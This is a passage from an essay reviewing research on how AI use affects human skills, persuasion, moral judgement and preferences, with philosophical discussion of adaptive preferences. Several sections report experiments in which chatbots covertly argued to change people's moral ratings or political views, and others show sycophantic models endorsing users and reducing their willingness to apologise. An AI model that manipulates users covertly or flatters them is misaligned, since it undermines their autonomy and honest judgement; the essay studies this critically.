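Three trials from 2026 tested whether people also try less hard after AI is taken away. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people a series of problems with or without an AI assistant in a sidebar, then removed the assistant without warning for the last three problems. People could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

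| Trial | People analysed | Solved without AI: AI group | Solved without AI: control group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first trial exaggerated the difference. It excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the early problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass this check by copying the AI's answers. The second trial instead tested everyone without AI at the start. The difference in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.24).

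In the second trial, 61% of AI users said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. Those who had asked for hints solved 76% and skipped 5%, much like the control group. The groups had done about equally well on the first test, but people chose how to use the AI, so other differences between them may explain the gap.

People don't forget fractions in fifteen minutes, so these results can't show deskilling in the usual sense. The control group had just practised on eleven or twelve problems, while many in the AI group had practised on very few. The AI group may also have resented losing the assistant, and they faced no penalty for quitting. Liu and colleagues propose that people get used to having a problem solved in seconds, so working alone feels harder. Each use of AI would then make the next more attractive. In the skill model, this would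 lower *u* before *S* changed, and the loss of patience could then lead to a loss of skill.

That would take time to show, but the trials tested people immediately. If a follow-up a week later found that people's willingness to try had returned, they had probably lost it because they were annoyed or because working without the AI briefly felt slow.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) varied reliance more directly, by changing the price of AI help. People solved logic puzzles before, during and after a phase in which some could pay for help. People offered cheap help used more of it than those offered expensive help. Their scores without AI rose by 1.32, compared with 1.66 for the expensive-help group and 1.95 for people who had no AI. The skill model predicts this order if *h* is below *g*, but the difference between cheap help and none was only weakly significant.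 All three groups improved, so reliance slowed learning without reversing it.

### When people learn more with AI

In other trials, AI helped people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. When tested immediately afterwards without AI, those who had been allowed to use it scored 7.2 percentage points higher than those who had not (0.28 standard deviations). A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead (0.21 standard deviations), though that result was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.068). More of the AI group broke the rules during the first test, which may account for about a fifth of the initial gap, but nobody broke them during the second.

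The AI group spent less of their time writing and more reading and looking things up. Most asked the AI to explain ideas. The 9% who only had it do the work for them handed in much better essays than the control group, but when they wrote alone a week later, they no longer had an advantage.

Contractor and Reyes also averaged the results of 14 other experiments and found a gain of 0.19 standard deviations. The average includes experiments on tutors that teachers or researchers designed to help people learn, so it is a poor guide to what happens when someone uses an ordinary chatbot to finish their homework.

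Three trials of AI tutors reported in 2026 had very different results. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes one with 1,763 pupils in Sierra Leone, where randomly chosen mathematics classes used Google's tutor in half of their lessons for eight weeks. Scores in those classes rose by 0.26 standard deviations more than in other classes, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to the 60th. The tutor gave direct solutions in only 2.1% of its messages. Pupils worked in pairs, and teachers planned each lesson and led a discussion afterwards, so the gain can't be attributed to the tutor alone. Google ran the trial of its own product, although an outside organisation set and scored the tests.

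In 18 Tennessee middle schools, Oreopoulos and Low found that the Khan Academy learning platform produced similarly small gains with and without an AI tutor (*One Click Away*, 2026). Pupils seldom used the tutor, so the trial is better evidence of whether they will choose to use one than of what they learn from it. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and others, 2026) compared sections of the same course at a US university and found that access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. Grades measure skill less directly than an unaided test, but a drop of that size is hard to dismiss. Together, the trials give little support to the idea that people will learn from a product just because it is called a tutor.

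Workers can also learn from AI on the job. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied customer-support agents whose software suggested replies during chats with customers. During occasional software outages, agents who had worked with it still handled chats faster than they had before they got it, and the improvement was greater among those who had used it longer. The suggestions drew on the conversations of the best agents, so beginners could see in each chat what an expert would say. The agents still had to read each suggestion and decide whether to send it.

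How patent lawyers performed after using AI depended on their experience. A newsletter, The Signal, reports that David Autor and colleagues randomly gave some of 133 lawyers at 11 firms an AI drafting tool for three months. On a later test without the tool, those who had used it scored 0.32 standard deviations higher. Under the trial's registration, graders were not supposed to know who had used AI. Contractor and Reyes note that only the senior lawyers kept an advantage, and according to The Signal, the juniors produced more very good and more very poor drafts. An experienced lawyer can compare the tool's draft with the one they would have written, but a junior often can't tell which parts are worth copying.

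Yet law students also gained in an experiment that Daniel Schwarcz discusses in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* Those who had used AI to summarise legal materials were better afterwards at applying the rules without it. Perhaps it helped that they used the AI to organise the reading and did the reasoning themselves.

Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) used a strong program to rate 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play improved significantly after AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat leading players in 2016 and 2017, and players tried more new moves. Some of the improvement may be memorised openings, and a program will naturally give high ratings to moves that people learned from programs. Still, players who study with AI have to compete without it. Their careers depend on how well they play alone,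 so unlike most translators, they have a strong reason to understand the AI's choices.

### What people say about their own skills

Survey results are usually gloomier. In Rainie and Anderson's poll, many users thought they were becoming too dependent on AI. Shen and Tamkin cite one survey in which knowledge workers reported putting in less mental effort when they used AI, and another that linked frequent AI use to weaker critical thinking.

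These surveys are weaker evidence because they ask people whether they have lost skills, and most have had no occasion to find out. An accountant whose software works every day never learns how well she would manage without it. Liu and colleagues similarly argue that people who seldom work unaided lose track of what they can do. The most dependent users may therefore be the worst judges of their own skill. Some respondents may also report a loss because they have read that AI makes people stupid.

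Even experts misjudge how AI affects their work. In an experiment by Joel Becker and colleagues (2025), experienced programmers expected AI to speed them up by 24%, but it slowed them down by 19%. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students who had used AI estimated fairly accurately how much it had helped them, while those who had not used it overestimated its benefit. The programmers who learned Trio with AI also correctly reported that they had learned less than the others. So people's impressions can be useful just after a specific task, but their impressions of how their abilities have changed over two years are much harder to trust. A test without AI would be a better measure of that change.

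### Why the results differ

Whether people lose skills depends largely on whether they or the AI do the thinking. Contractor and Reyes list six experiments in which researchers gave learners the same AI but steered a randomly chosen group towards using it for help rather than answers, for example by withholding solutions or requiring notes. The steering raised later test scores in four experiments, by between 0.13 and 0.78 standard deviations, and made no clear difference in the other two. These experiments are better evidence than the comparisons between people who chose to ask for hints and those who chose to ask for answers.

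Hints are not always better, though. Fan describes a semester-long trial with 329 students in which specific instructions led to revisions far more often than questions that only asked students to reflect on their work. Beginners often didn't know enough to act on the questions.

This may be why prior knowledge matters. Senior lawyers kept more than juniors, and stronger pupils in Sierra Leone gained the most. But the expertise has to be in the particular skill the task requires. Most of the programmers in the Trio experiment had at least four years' experience, but the AI group scored lower at every level of experience because the library was new to all of them. The call-centre results suggest that beginners can also gain if the AI shows them good examples of a task they repeat many times a day.

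Whether people lose skills also depends on how they use the time AI saves them. Contractor and Reyes gave everyone the same 35 minutes, so students who saved time on writing could spend it on reading. Outside a laboratory, they might stop early. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of Chinese secondary students by Strömberg and colleagues, in which the harm to exam results was concentrated among AI users who finished their homework fastest. AI users did just as well in the exam as other students if they spent as long on their homework.

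The largest gap in the evidence is on long-term use. Many of the experiments lasted under an hour, and most of the others lasted weeks or months. The Norwegian colonoscopy study ran for more than three years, but it had no comparison group of endoscopists who never used AI. In the skill model, the translator who starts at 60 loses one point in the first quarter and 16 points in ten quarters, so a three-month trial would probably miss the decline. Short trials can also exaggerate harm if people are still learning to use the tool well. A convincing test for deskilling would follow experienced workers who use AI and similar workers who do not for several years, and test both groups without AI every few months.

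### When losing a skill matters

Many skill losses are harmless. Few people mind that they can no longer do long division quickly, because calculators are cheap and rarely wrong. A translator who forgets how to format a bibliography has lost little, particularly if she spends the time saved on something harder. In Stigler and Becker's terms, she would then be letting one kind of capital run down while building up another.

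Losing a skill matters more if the AI is sometimes unavailable. In colonoscopy, for example, AI raises adenoma detection by about 8 percentage points when it is on, according to a review of 20 randomised trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite. If it really does lower detection by 6 points when it is off, a clinic's overall detection rate would rise only if it used AI in more than about 43% of examinations. But if the doctors in those trials had already become 6 points worse without AI, the true gain would be only about 2 points, and the clinic would need to use AI in more than about 74%. On the Polish figures alone, the overall rate would fall however often the clinic used AI, since detection was lower than before even with the AI on.

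Losing a skill also matters if people need it to check the AI's work. A programmer who can't find errors won't notice when the AI makes one. People need some skills in order to learn others. Liu and colleagues point out that a calculator can do fractions, but a child who never understands them will struggle with algebra.

Some losses are easier to reverse than others. If the translator whose skill had fallen to 44 went back to doing all her work without AI, in the model she would need about ten quarters to reach 80. In practice she would probably need less time, because people usually relearn things faster than they first learned them. A beginner who never had the skill lacks that advantage. She would need paid practice and somebody to correct her work, and both become harder to find as experienced translators retire.

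## Can talking with AI systems shift values directly?

Our translator may ask a chatbot whether to take a better-paid job in another city, or whether she was wrong to shout at a colleague. The answers could affect what she cares about as well as what she does next, even though nobody pays her to agree with them. Researchers have tested this with AI that stayed neutral, argued for a moral view, slipped arguments into everyday conversations or flattered the user. How much people changed, and for how long, depended heavily on which of these the AI did.

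### An AI that takes no side

Rahman and colleagues tested the mildest case, in which they told the AI to help people think without recommending an action or promoting any value. Their 200 US participants read three real dilemmas one at a time, including a choice between a senior job in another city and staying where a partner wanted to live. They wrote advice on each dilemma and then filled in a third of the Schwartz values questionnaire. For the second dilemma only, three quarters of the participants talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes before writing their advice. The others read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations in the dilemma.

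The main score was the weight people gave to personal values (openness to change and self-enhancement) minus the weight they gave to social ones (conservation and self-transcendence). Compared with the readers, people who had talked to an AI moved towards personal values by 0.31 to 0.43 points on the six-point scale, depending on the model, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations (*d*). After the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI, the differences were between −0.06 and +0.08 points, and none was statistically significant. About a third of this narrowing came from a rise in the readers' scores, so writing about such dilemmas may itself draw attention to personal interests.

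Higher scores for achievement and power account for most of the shift. Self-transcendence lost relative weight, as Schwartz's circle predicts, but largely because people who had talked to an AI gave somewhat higher ratings overall and the researchers subtract each person's average. The raw ratings for self-transcendence fell by at most 0.2 points, so these people cared more about success for a while but not clearly less about others.

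The AI may not have caused all of this. People who talked to it spent nearly four minutes longer on the dilemma than the readers did, and the extra thought alone could have had some effect.

A shift that lasts for one decision can still matter. If the translator accepts the job in the other city, she will have moved even if her priorities return to normal the next day. Whether repeated conversations add up is a different question. Suppose each conversation shifts a score by *k* points and a share *r* of the shift remains when the next one begins. The total then levels off at

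*k* / (1 − *r*)

With *k* = 0.4 and *r* = 0, the shift never exceeds 0.4 points, however often she talks to the AI. If *r* were 0.75, the shift would reach 1.6 points. The experiment suggests that *r* is close to zero for a neutral assistant, but each person had only one conversation.

Deliberate attempts to change people's values can have longer-lasting effects. Rahman and colleagues cite a 30-minute exercise that Sharon Arieli, Adam Grant and Lilach Sagiv designed in 2014 to make people care more about others. Its effects were still detectable four weeks later.

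### An AI that argues about right and wrong

For *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people in Hong Kong rate eight scenarios from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one, a manager promotes a relative despite her poor performance. After rating each scenario, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes. For four of the scenarios, the chatbot discussed the scenario and tried to change their rating without telling them it was doing so. For the other four, it chatted about something harmless, such as whether they preferred dogs or cats. Participants then rated the scenario again, and 47 of them rated the scenarios a third time about two weeks later.

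| What the chatbot did | First rating | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Talked about something else (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The chatbot shifted people's ratings by 1.25 points toward strictness and by half a point toward leniency. Teng and colleagues report these immediate changes as effect sizes of 1.58 and 0.83, and larger ones for the two-week follow-up. Dividing the immediate changes by the average spread of the ratings gives only about 0.95 and 0.58, so the changes in points are a better measure of how far people moved.

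One weakness of the design is that the chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, arguing for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. Ratings tend to drift that way anyway, through regression to the mean. Someone who gives an 8 partly because of a passing mood will probably give a lower number next time. The steady average in the last row doesn't rule this out, because if one scenario drifts from 3 to 4 and another from 8 to 7, their average stays at 5.5.

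In response, Teng and colleagues split the scenarios that people had not discussed into those first rated above 5 and those first rated below. Neither set's ratings changed significantly during the five minutes, while ratings of the discussed scenarios did, so regression to the mean can't explain the immediate effect. Over the next two weeks, ratings of the undiscussed scenarios that had started above 5 fell significantly, while ratings of the discussed ones stayed about the same as they were just after the chat. Teng and colleagues conclude that the persuasion lasted. But if the undiscussed ratings were falling towards the discussed ones, the difference between them was shrinking. Teng and colleagues don't report the best test, which would compare first and last ratings for discussed and undiscussed scenarios that had started equally high.

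It is also unclear how much the chatbot's arguments mattered. People may moderate an extreme rating just because they have thought about a case for five minutes, and the participants who talked about dogs and cats had no chance to do that. A group that discussed the same scenarios with a neutral chatbot would have separated the effect of the arguments from the effect of thinking about the case.

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) dealt with regression to the mean by pushing people towards two different principles. First, 124 people judged whether a harmful act was acceptable in each of 20 dilemmas. A week later, they discussed every dilemma with one of two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o and judged it again. One version argued for following moral rules and the other for whatever produced the best overall outcome. Two weeks after that, people judged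 the same dilemmas alone.

The researchers scored the answers with a method developed by Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski. In ten of the dilemmas, the harmful act does a lot of good, so rules and outcomes conflict. In the other ten it does little good, and both count against it. Let *L* be the share of acts a person rejects when the benefit is little and *G* the share they reject when it is great. Their concern for outcomes, *U*, and for rules, *D*, are

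*U* = *L* − *G*

*D* = *G* / (1 − *U*)

Suppose someone rejects 90% of the acts with little benefit and 60% of those with great benefit, so *U* is 0.30 and *D* is 0.86. If she later rejects 90% and 30%, *U* doubles to 0.60 and *D* falls only to 0.75, so she has mainly become more concerned with outcomes. If she instead rejects 60% and 30%, *U* stays at 0.30 but *D* falls to 0.43, so she has become more willing to accept harm whether or not it does much good.

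Each version of the AI raised the score for its own principle and barely changed the other. Concern for rules rose by 0.83 standard deviations among people who talked to the rule-based AI, and was still 0.60 above its starting level two weeks later. Concern for outcomes rose by 0.84 in the other group and was still up by 0.68. The groups started almost level, and regression to the mean would have affected both in the same way. This is therefore better evidence than Teng and colleagues' that an AI can change moral judgements for at least two weeks.

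But people answered the same 20 dilemmas each time, so they may have remembered their earlier answers or the AI's arguments. About a fifth of the 160 participants also dropped out.

### Hidden arguments and open ones

In these experiments, the researchers chose what people discussed. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people choose their own subjects. They built a chatbot and paid 3,160 registered voters in three US states to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, some participants' chatbots began arguing against their view of a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. These chatbots raised the subject only when it fitted the conversation. Eight weeks later, some of the people who had used the unmodified version had a single conversation in which a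 chatbot openly challenged their view.

The eight weeks of hidden argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, the hidden argument moved opinion by about 1 percentage point, which was not statistically significant, and the open conversation moved it by about 21 points.

Hidden persuasion had little effect partly because the chatbot rarely attempted it. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in this group never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to create more openings. The mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Velez and colleagues estimate that the effect on people who received a hidden argument was 0.068 standard deviations,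 still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect was growing.

The comparison favours the open conversation in one respect, because the researchers measured its effect immediately. A side experiment suggests how much of that effect might have lasted. Participants were required to talk with a chatbot that spoke well of social media, which made their opinions of social media more favourable by 0.17 standard deviations. Three weeks later, the effect was 0.10. If the effect of the open conversation about basic income faded at the same rate, it would be about 0.22 after three weeks, roughly six times that of the hidden arguments.

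These results may not apply equally to values. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few people have firm opinions about it, and most people's values are probably harder to change. But an AI that favoured ambition over family could do so whenever someone asked about a job or a partner, which would give it far more chances to influence people than arguing about basic income would. Its bias might also be harder to notice. Participants whose chatbot argued about basic income were somewhat more likely to find it biased, and less willing to keep using it.

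People's views may also change while they write with an AI's help. Teng and colleagues cite experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026), in which biased writing assistants shifted people's attitudes on social issues even when the researchers had warned them about the bias. Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance could explain this. It could also happen to someone who drafts letters with AI every day but never asks it for an opinion.

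### Flattery and the willingness to apologise

An AI can also influence people by agreeing with them too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models also sided with the writer, on average, in 51% of 2,000 online forum posts where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

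In one of their experiments, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own past with an AI that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. On seven-point scales, those who got endorsement felt about one point more in the right than the others, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in two other experiments, where people read a single reply about an imagined conflict. Telling people that the reply came from a person rather than an AI made no significant difference to these judgements. When people wrote to the other party in the conflict, half of those who had received endorsement apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of those who had not.

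These experiments had no neutral AI, so they can't show whether the AI's endorsement made people less willing to apologise or its disapproval made them more willing. Cheng and colleagues say they left out a neutral AI because people often took neutral replies as approval. In a later experiment with 1,099 people that did include one, a single conversation with a flattering AI did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Disapproval may therefore account for part of the earlier result, although blaming someone is not the same as refusing to apologise.

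Even if flattery caused the effect, people's values may not have changed. A man who decides he was right to miss a friend's wedding sees less reason to apologise, but he may care about the friend as much as ever. Cheng and colleagues did not follow up with participants, so their study does not show how long the effect lasted or whether any friendships suffered.

The experiment with the neutral AI comes from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), which also reports a three-week trial with 1,364 people. Most of them had 12 conversations about personal matters with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, and the rest had none. People generally preferred to take such matters to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among those who talked to the flattering AI than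 among those who talked to the neutral one. The flattered group was also slightly less satisfied with its real-life social contacts (5.51 against 5.70), but it did not spend less time with other people and was no less intellectually humble.

Ibrahim and colleagues think that people begin to judge their friends against an AI that seems to understand them without effort. The neutral group felt 0.56 points better understood by other people than by the AI. In the flattered group the gap was only 0.13 points, and this smaller gap statistically accounted for about two fifths of the loss of satisfaction. Liu and colleagues similarly suggest that people who get used to instant answers find it harder to work alone.

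These effects are small, about 0.2 standard deviations, and the trial was designed to elicit them. Its topics included questionable plans, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where flattery could do the most harm. The trial also ended when the conversations did, so it can't show whether people's satisfaction with their friends recovered.

### Following advice and handing over a decision

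People who like being flattered may return to an AI that flatters them. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three kinds of AI without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. The people who chose it were more likely than the others to say it had understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

An AI can also become more appealing with repeated use, even if it doesn't flatter people. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to an AI about relationships on five consecutive days. The AI had summaries of some people's earlier conversations or their answers to a long personal survey, and no personal information about the others. How close people felt to the AI, and how competent and useful they thought it was, depended more on repeated use than on the personal information it had. Talking to it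 for five days could also affect how willing people said they were to ask other people for advice.

Akbulut and colleagues cite two studies of whether people follow advice from AI. Luettgau and colleagues (2025) found that people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations with it. Landes and colleagues (2026) varied the reasons an AI gave for its moral advice and found that people seldom adopted the advice when the reasons were bad.

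The second result helps separate two kinds of reliance. If the translator takes the job because the AI pointed out that the new city has better schools, she has still made her own decision, but if she would have taken it whatever reasons the AI gave, she has handed the decision over. The experiment by Landes and colleagues suggests that people don't usually hand over moral questions in this way, at least when they can see the reasons. Someone who has followed good advice for a year might stop reading the reasons, which an experiment could test by giving people bad reasons after months of use.

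### Is a changed verdict a changed value?

A verdict depends on what people think happened as well as on what they value. Suppose someone rates the manager who promoted a relative by multiplying how unfair the promotion seems, *f*, by how much fairness matters to her, *w*. A chatbot could lower her rating from 7.2 to 6.3 by changing either number. (The numbers are invented.)

| What changes | *f* | *w* | Her rating | Her rating of a new case with *f* = 6 |
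|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 8 | 0.90 | 7.2 | 5.4 |
| The promotion seems less unfair | 7 | 0.90 | 6.3 | 5.4 |
| Fairness matters less to her | 8 | 0.79 | 6.3 | 4.7 |

Only the change in *w* affects her judgement of the new case, and only that is a change in a value.

Teng and colleagues' results look more like changes in *f*. To make people more lenient, the researchers instructed their chatbot to bring up pressure on the wrongdoer, whether the harm could be undone, and similar considerations, which are mostly facts about the case. The chatbot also made many of the same people stricter about one scenario and more lenient about another. That is easier to explain if they learned something about each case than if the importance they gave to fairness had changed. People who became more lenient also did not want significantly milder punishments. Teng and colleagues reply that punishment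 is a separate response, and that they had not tried to change it with the chatbot.

Lyu and colleagues came closer to testing new cases in a second experiment. 274 Americans judged the 20 dilemmas with the rule-based AI, with the outcome-based AI or alone, then rated 11 proposed policies that nobody had discussed, including compulsory vaccination, the death penalty and gun restrictions. The rule-based AI increased people's concern for rules, and this increase was associated with less willingness to vote for each policy, by roughly 0.2 to 0.5 points on a seven-point scale. The outcome-based AI had no comparable effect. Lyu and colleagues had predicted this, because people who care about outcomes can still disagree about what a policy's outcomes will be.

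This may be a change in values, but a simpler explanation is that people had just spent a long session hearing reasons to say no, and went on saying no to whatever came next. Moral rules counted against the harmful act in nearly every dilemma. People also turned against policies favoured by the left and by the right, which fits this explanation. The estimates also depend on a correlation between people's concern for rules and their views on policy, and that correlation may have other causes. People rated the policies in the same session, so the experiment can't show whether the effect on new questions lasted.

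The longest-lasting changes in moral judgement were therefore in verdicts on cases people had already discussed. When Rahman and colleagues measured people's values rather than their verdicts on cases, the change had disappeared by the next task, but their AI was not trying to persuade anyone. None of these experiments gave people the Schwartz questionnaire weeks after an AI had argued with them.

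Such a study could recruit people who want to become more generous, for example, to avoid changing anyone's values against their will. Researchers would randomly assign participants to discuss generosity with an AI that argued for it, a neutral AI, or a person who used the same arguments as the first AI, or to have no conversation. The group with no conversation would be essential, because people who want to change may do so without help. The group that talked to a person would show whether AI has a greater effect than a person does, since friends and teachers change people's values too.

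The researchers would need to give participants the Schwartz questionnaire before the conversations, a month after the last one and a year after it. They would also need to ask participants to judge new cases, and observe choices that require a sacrifice, such as giving up a paid afternoon to help a stranger. Friends who didn't know which group a participant was in could report whether they had noticed a difference.

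The study would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, each group needs about 16/*d*² people, which is 100 per group for a difference of 0.4 and 1,600 for a difference of 0.1. Even the smaller difference would be worth finding if it lasted, because Lersch found that adults' values typically shift by only about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. If people changed only their verdicts on the cases they had discussed, the AI had probably changed their beliefs about those cases. If they also scored higher on benevolence and gave up more of their afternoons a year later, that would be strong evidence that their values had changed.

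## When a change in preferences is a loss

Suppose researchers follow our translator for ten years and establish beyond doubt that her preferences have changed. At 30 she loved translating and would have accepted lower pay to keep doing it. At 40 she leaves all of it to AI, prefers checking drafts, and can't understand why she used to spend whole mornings on a paragraph. At 30 she would have seen this change as a loss, but now she thinks she has grown out of a fussy habit.

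The older self would probably also have been satisfied if she had kept translating, so her satisfaction with how things turned out seems a weak reason to side with her, even though she has tried both ways of working.

### Why being glad afterwards settles so little

People often decide by asking what they will be glad of later. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, gives the example of choosing one evening between watching a film and working on an unfinished paper. Harman expected to be glad the next day of having worked, and this was a good reason to work.

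The same reasoning goes wrong for a fourteen-year-old girl who is thinking about having a baby. She knows she would love the child and never wish she had waited. Most people still think she should wait. If she waits and has a child at 28, she will be glad of that too. The reasoning therefore implies both that she should have a baby now and that she should wait, so it must sometimes be faulty.

Harman sets aside the cases that are easy to explain, such as a drug that makes people happy with terrible choices, or misleading evidence that a risky expedition has succeeded. The girl's love for her child would be perfectly reasonable, and she would not be wrong about anything, so the mistake must lie in a principle Harman calls Reflection for Desires. According to this principle, if you reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, and you will be no worse at judging then, you should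 have that preference now.

Harman also considers joining the Army Reserves in peacetime. A person who likes to challenge authority might become tough and respectful in the army, and come to value both traits. Harman argues that expecting to value them is not a good reason to join. Similarly, a 30-year-old translator can't justify giving up translation by predicting that she will be content at 40.

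Always judging a change by the person's earlier preferences would be no better. A man who has stopped drinking may now enjoy evenings he would once have found dull, and a student may come to love music that used to bore her. If earlier preferences always took priority, no education could count as an improvement. Philosophers have therefore looked for another test, usually one based on how the change came about.

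### Preferences that shrink to fit

*Sour Grapes* (2016), first published in 1983, starts from the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox stops wanting the grapes only because it can't have them, and the philosopher Jon Elster calls this an adaptive preference. A utilitarian who aimed only to satisfy as many wants as possible would see no harm in keeping the grapes from the fox, since it no longer wants them. Elster asks why such a preference should count in deciding who gets what.

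*Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* points out that one can satisfy people by changing the world to fit their preferences or by changing their preferences to fit the world. An AI company could satisfy more readers by producing better translations or by getting them used to worse ones.

By Elster's criterion, a preference is suspect if someone holds it because the alternatives were out of reach and they adjusted to this without noticing. The criterion fits a beginning translator who can't find paid practice because the low-paid jobs are now done by machine, and who says after two years of rejections that translating is tedious anyway. Her lack of interest is not evidence that the market has been good for her.

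The usual objection is that some adaptation is wise. A dancer who ruins her knee and learns to love choreography is better off than one who keeps longing to perform. Elster agrees, and opens the chapter with the Alcoholics Anonymous prayer for serenity. When people know their limits and deliberately reshape their wants, Elster calls it character planning, and it need not threaten their autonomy.

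In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) finds several versions of this distinction in Elster's book and objects to all of them. Elster sometimes describes adaptation as purely causal, but Colburn objects that deliberate planning has causes too. Elsewhere, Elster seems to distinguish adaptation from planning by saying that it is unconscious, but people also get hungry and sleepy unconsciously, and this doesn't threaten their autonomy.

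Elster also suggests that in character planning, people's wants follow from their preferences about what to want. Colburn objects with an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A woman whose family raised her to obey her husband doesn't want to wash the dishes, and wishes she didn't mind. If she got her wish, the change would follow from a preference about what to want. But her upbringing gave her that preference, so it is hard to see the result as her own choice.

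Colburn proposes asking whether the influence is covert, meaning that it could no longer explain the preference if the person knew about it. For example, a cinema might flash pictures of ice cream on the screen too briefly for anyone to notice, so that people in the audience start to want ice cream and believe that they simply like the taste. If they found out about the pictures, they would either think of their own reasons for wanting ice cream or come to see the desire as an unwelcome craving. Either way, the pictures alone would not explain a desire that they sincerely accepted.

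We can test this on the translator by telling her that she lost interest in translating because it stopped paying. If she answers that she knows, and decided to make the best of it, she planned the change. If she keeps her new preference only as long as she believes that careful translation was never worth the trouble, she is in the fox's position.

However, the test seems too strict for some people and too lenient for others. A man of 50 who once hoped to be a concert pianist may have stopped wanting it without noticing why. By Colburn's standard his autonomy has suffered, but it is hard to see what he would gain from wanting it again. A worker with only one employer in town passes the test if she knowingly trains herself to enjoy a dull job. The problem in her case may be that she had so few options, which a test of her preferences can't detect.

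### Choosing on behalf of someone you have not yet become

Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, argues that the same adaptive preference can be bad for a person from one point in time and good from another. This is possible because some experiences are transformative. The philosopher L. A. Paul uses that term for experiences that people can't imagine properly until they have had them, and that also change what they care about most. Paul's main example is having a child. Another is becoming a vampire, which your vampire friends all recommend, but only after the change has altered what they care about.

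The usual advice for making a decision is to estimate how good each outcome would be and choose the best. But someone facing a transformative choice doesn't know what the new life would be like, and her preferences may change once she is living it. Paul proposes that she instead ask whether she wants to discover that life and who she would become in it. On this view, a change in preferences would be acceptable if she chose it in order to make that discovery.

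This is good advice for a translator who, out of curiosity, decides to spend a year working entirely through AI, knowing that her tastes may change. It is bad advice for someone deciding whether to try heroin, even though that would also be a discovery. It doesn't apply to most people who come to depend on AI, because they hand over one email, then a few more, and never face a choice about whether to become someone else.

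Richard Pettigrew's answer, in a 2019 book, is that people should value each option by a weighted average of how much their past, present and future selves would value it. Suppose the translator rates a year of practising her craft at 10 and a year of delegating it to AI at 4, but delegating would turn her into someone who rates practising at 3 and delegating at 12.

If she keeps practising, her present and future selves both give that life a 10, so the average is 10. If she delegates, her present self gives it a 4 and her future self gives it a 12. With a weight of *w* on the present self, the average is

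4*w* + 12(1 − *w*)

This is above 10 if *w* is less than 0.25, so she should delegate unless her present self has at least a quarter of the weight. If her past self, the student who gave up her evenings to learn the craft, would have rated the options as her present self does, she should keep practising as long as the two selves together have at least a quarter of the weight.

The method is helpful when each self has a reasonable claim, as when a young person who cares only about adventure is choosing a career that will also have to suit them as a 45-year-old parent. It gives them a reason to compromise, and makes them decide how much they are willing to sacrifice for their future self. But Pettigrew doesn't think one set of weights is right for everybody, so two people with identical ratings may reach opposite decisions. The average is also meaningless unless a rating of 12 represents the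 same amount of value for each self.

Weighting works worst when a product is designed to make its users easy to please. If delegating led the translator to rate it at 100, her present self would need about 94% of the weight for the average to come out against delegating. Pettigrew's average counts a rating in full regardless of how the person came to have it, which was Elster's concern.

### Values that come ready-made

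People can also lose something by adopting a value that is too simple. Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, describes a relative's long European holiday with two friends who wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. The friends turned down the opera because it involved too little walking, and cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily targets. They had probably never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

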